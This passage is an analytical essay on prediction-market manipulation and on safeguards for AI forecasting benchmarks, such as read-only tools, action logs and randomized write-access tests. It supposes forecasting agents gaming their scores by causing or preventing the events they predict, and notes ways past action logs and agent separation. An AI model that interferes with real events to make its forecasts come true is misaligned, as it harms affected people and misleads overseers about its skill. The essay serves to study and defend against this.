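Traders do act on these incentives. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A holder of the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level.

The contract launched on 12 February 2026, so the researchers, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, could compare Bitcoin trading before and after. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, net order flow in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the outcome was almost even just before the close, because a push is most likely to decide those. In these windows, the price reversed about a quarter of its final movement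 within ten seconds after the close, whereas the effect of trades based on real news should have lasted.

Dai and colleagues then selected about 1,600 windows in which the final order flow was largest compared with the rest of the window. Normally, a side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the selected windows, when the late orders went against that side, it lost 34% of the time. This figure alone doesn't prove intent, because a burst of orders for any reason would overturn some bets. Dealers who had sold the contracts might have traded Bitcoin to offset their risk, but this seems unlikely to explain the bursts. An almost decided contract leaves little risk to offset, and a dealer would normally build up such a position gradually, not in one burst at the end.

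About 243,000 wallets traded the contract. Together, 821 of them gained $8.2 million in the selected windows and broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. The researchers identified the 821 by their profits, so the group may include some that were just lucky.

The contract's rules made a large difference. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the final order flow rose by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, those wallets made $8,000. The unusual order flow,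 which the researchers had not selected for profit, largely disappeared too. This is stronger evidence that the change mattered, because wallets chosen for their past profits usually do worse later even if the rules stay the same.

### Streams, charts and a congressman

Moving an online counter, such as a song's stream count, can cost less than moving the price of Bitcoin. In late June 2026, streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose 70% overnight, taking it to the top of Spotify's US chart, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026). Kalshi was taking bets on which artists would have a US number one that month. Traders had put Todd's chance at about 2.5%, according to Castle, which sells bot protection.

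*Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) reports that Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and the song dropped to fourth place, but Kalshi had already paid out. One trader calculated odds of 77 octillion to one against the song's jump happening by chance. That suggests something unusual happened, but Spotify did not confirm a connection with the betting, and nobody has proved that Kalshi traders bought the streams.

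Settling the question later or using the latest figures, as ForecastBench does for data series, would have given the right answer. FABench's rule of using the first published figure would have made the false figure permanent.

Responsibility is clearer in the case of George Santos, a former US congressman. In February 2026 he made a series of large trades on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) finds that he then made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, to move the price. He made $17,839.57. Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times his profit. *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the federal regulator had already fined him and barred him from trading for three years. Santos needed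 no technical skill to decide the event or to mislead other traders about it.

### How long a false price lasts

Economists have often argued that other traders quickly undo any attempt to manipulate a market price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this on 817 Manifold markets in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* In each market, they chose at random whether to bet Yes and raise the price by five percentage points, bet No and lower it by five, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

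Other traders partly reversed the price changes, quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading or a counterpart on another platform were harder to manipulate. Manifold had only about 10,000 active users at the time, and they could donate their winnings to charity but not cash them out. However, a follow-up experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their bets worked partly because they were small, since a price that has moved five points still looks plausible.

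Large markets may correct themselves much faster. In a Kalshi study described by Michigan Public, a trader put more than a million dollars on one candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and the odds moved for only nine seconds. This is a single case, and Kalshi has an interest in the result. The difference suggests that a benchmark baseline from a small Manifold market needs more protection than one from a busy Kalshi market.

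How far one trader can move a market price also depends on how the other traders behave. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which one very rich trader had a biased view of the race. This trader could shift the price only temporarily, but the shift was larger and lasted longer when others learned slowly or moved their own estimates toward the market price. AI agents that copy market prices and also trade would resemble the traders who followed the price, so a false price might take longer to correct if such agents became common.

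Markets can also fail when the traders decide the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two participants who trade in a market and then take an action that affects the result, as when people bet on an election and then vote in it. The model has two kinds of equilibrium, depending on what the participants believe. In one, prices reveal the outcome that the traders' private information implies. In the other, the traders in effect collude and the price gives no useful information, which would make it a poor baseline for a benchmark of agents. The model has only two players, so it can't show how often this happens in large markets.

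### An agent that judges its own question

On Manifold, a question's author can also decide how it resolves. Terminator2, an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, asked in *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* whether any such agent would earn more than 10% on its prediction-market bets by the end of 2026. Terminator2 said it would resolve the question itself. It was running its own prediction-market portfolio, with 12 positions, and placed a small bet on Yes. It also promoted the question on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

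Terminator2 could therefore influence all four targets. It could make the event happen by trading well, decide which evidence counted, move the price with its bets, and sway other traders in the comments. It disclosed its stake and doesn't seem to have abused its position. When a user suggested that a bot called Dagonet had already met the conditions, a quick Yes resolution would have paid off Terminator2's own bet, but it replied that someone still had to verify the bot's returns and its independence from its owner.

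That is a conflict of interest, not manipulation. The other evidence doesn't show an AI agent altering an outcome to improve a forecast either. Santos is a person, and the source of the extra Spotify streams is unknown. Dai and colleagues could see wallets but not who or what controlled them. Traders who placed orders in the last seconds of so many five-minute windows probably used software, but a program that carries out its owner's plan is different from a forecasting agent that discovers by itself that interference would improve its score. The market evidence shows that traders can interfere with outcomes and do so when enough money is at stake, but it doesn't show how readily AI agents would do the same.

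### What benchmark rules cover

The basic rules of FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament forbid human involvement in the forecasts and require a comment explaining each one. Bot makers must also share their code or a description of how the bot works, and Metaculus may inspect the code. These rules help to establish that a forecast is the bot's own work, but they don't address whether the bot influences the event. An inspector would notice code written to vote in online polls, but might see nothing unusual in the code of a general-purpose agent that decided to vote.

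Metaculus said bots in the 2024 edition of its bot competition could use any resources generally available to human forecasters. That wording was presumably about research, but people can also use email and social media to influence events. Metaculus's general competition rules require entrants to follow applicable law and its terms of use. Those rules would prohibit fraud, but they probably wouldn't prohibit an agent from honestly fixing bugs so that a software release comes out on time.

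ForecastBench accepts forecasts from systems that teams run themselves, and Bastani and colleagues explain that teams need not publish their code. The benchmark releases resolved forecasts starting 14 days after submission, so outsiders can look for entries that predicted surprises suspiciously well, but they can't see what the system did in the meantime.

Prophet Arena leaves the least room for action, because its forecasting models only read evidence that a separate agent has gathered. FutureX agents do their own research, so whether they can act depends on each agent's tools. They have up to half an hour per question, which is enough time to post a comment or cast a vote.

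Benchmarks could adopt a more direct rule from prediction markets. Kalshi prohibits members from trading on any contract whose outcome they can influence. A benchmark could ask each team to declare which questions it can influence, then exclude the team's forecasts on them. AI companies would have to declare quite a few. For example, Castle describes a Polymarket question about which company's model will lead the Arena leaderboard at the end of 2026. Google DeepMind enters systems in ForecastBench, so this rule would exclude its forecasts on a question like that.

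### Limiting what the agent can reach

The simplest technical safeguard is to give agents read-only tools, which let them search and open pages but not post, vote, edit or trade. This blocks most ways of influencing events, but agents can still affect the outcome when a question is about streams, page views or downloads. For example, an agent that plays a song a thousand times adds a thousand streams. Evaluators can avoid this problem by serving stored copies of pages, so that the original site receives one visit however often agents read the page.

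Sealed forecasts, which nobody else can read until the question resolves, can't influence the event by being announced, but the agent can still influence it by acting. An agent that forecast a 90% chance of the software release can spend the days after the deadline making sure the release happens. Its tools therefore have to stay restricted until the question resolves. This is feasible for a one-week FutureX question, but hardly for a ForecastBench question that takes years to resolve if the agent runs on someone else's system.

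Evaluators can also choose events that are hard to influence, such as earthquakes or national economic growth. Castle considers a market most at risk when it is large and close, depends on a number that users generate, and resolves at a precise time. A question about total streams over a month is safer than one about the top song on a given day, just as an average price made the Bitcoin contract safer. But evaluators can misjudge which events an agent can influence. Few people would have expected trading on Polymarket to disturb the Bitcoin market on Binance, because in a typical five-minute window traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

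This safeguard also makes it harder to find questions that have no market price to copy. Many of those questions concern small events that a few emails might change, such as events in local politics or a company's internal deadlines.

Action logs are useful when evaluators can't avoid questions whose outcomes the agent could influence. If the software records every message, edit and payment, an auditor can compare them with the questions the agent was answering. The log has to come from the evaluators' own systems, because a team could omit actions from its own log. Even a complete log can miss influence that passes through someone else, for example if the agent hires a person to do the work. An auditor also can't tell from the log whether an action affected the outcome.

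### Measuring influence by random assignment

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) test whether predictions change outcomes by assigning Yes and No predictions at random and comparing how often the event follows each. Random assignment is needed because a good forecaster says Yes more often when an event is likely, so the outcomes would differ even if nobody had heard the predictions. Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets on Manifold work in the same way.

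If the event happens at a rate of $\alpha_0$ in one group and $\alpha_1$ in the other, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the two rates, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$N=3.84\times\frac{2\bar{\alpha}(1-\bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}.$$

Detecting an influence that raises the rate from 50% to 90% requires at least about 10 cases per group, while detecting one that raises it from 50% to 55% requires at least about 770. With that many cases, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many cases.

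Evaluators could use the same method to measure how an agent's write access, meaning its ability to post, edit or trade, affects outcomes. They would record all the agent's forecasts, made with read-only tools, before giving it write access for a random half of the questions. They would then compare how often the outcome the agent had thought more likely came true in each half. Counting how many events happened could hide the agent's influence, because it might cause some events and prevent others.

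Suppose the agent's favoured outcome happens 75% of the time without write access and 85% with it. The formula gives 123 questions per group, or about 250 per group for an 80% chance of detection. A whole season of FutureEval, with about 300 questions in all, would have only slightly better than even odds of detecting this influence, even though it could greatly change an agent's score. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so that acting on one doesn't affect another.

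The larger problem is that such a test gives an agent a motive and the means to interfere with real events. Assigning predictions at random raises a similar problem, because it involves giving people false forecasts. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that this could be unethical in medicine. Evaluators could instead create events for the test, such as a vote on a private forum or a market with paid volunteers. Nobody outside the test would be harmed, but an agent might behave differently if it recognised the setting as artificial.

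### Whether the safeguards remove the skill

These safeguards may test a weaker agent than the one people will use. Good human forecasters make phone calls and ask experts. When Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether MATS would open applications in March, the news excerpts misled it. An agent with an email account could have asked the organisers, but read-only tools prevent that. Some clients may even want the agent to influence the event. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* mentions the investment firm Third Point, whose investors profit partly because it replaces inefficient managers at the troubled companies it buys into.

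The objection is right that a read-only score can understate how much an agent would find out if it could ask questions. It is a much weaker defence of letting the agent influence events, because the ability to influence events doesn't help with the same tasks as the ability to research them. If an agent scores well by delaying software releases, its score is no evidence of how well it would forecast economic growth, which it can't affect. Someone who uses its forecasts to prepare for a disaster also needs to know how likely the disaster is, and would not want the agent to improve its score by making the disaster certain.

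Evaluators could limit an agent to actions that help its research. For example, the agent could write questions to outside experts, and a person could check each message before sending it. Comparing the agent's scores with and without this option would show how much the extra research helps. The agent could still influence the event, since a question from a stranger can prompt an organisation to reconsider a date, but much less than if it could use the web freely.

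A more serious limitation for safety is that a read-only test can't show whether an agent would interfere with the event it forecasts if its owner later gave it accounts and money. A replay of past events can't show this either, because nothing the agent does can affect them. People who deploy such an agent can reduce the risk by using one agent to forecast with read-only tools and another to act, without rewarding the second for making the forecasts come true. This protects the forecasts only if the agents can't coordinate, which is harder to ensure when both run on the same model.
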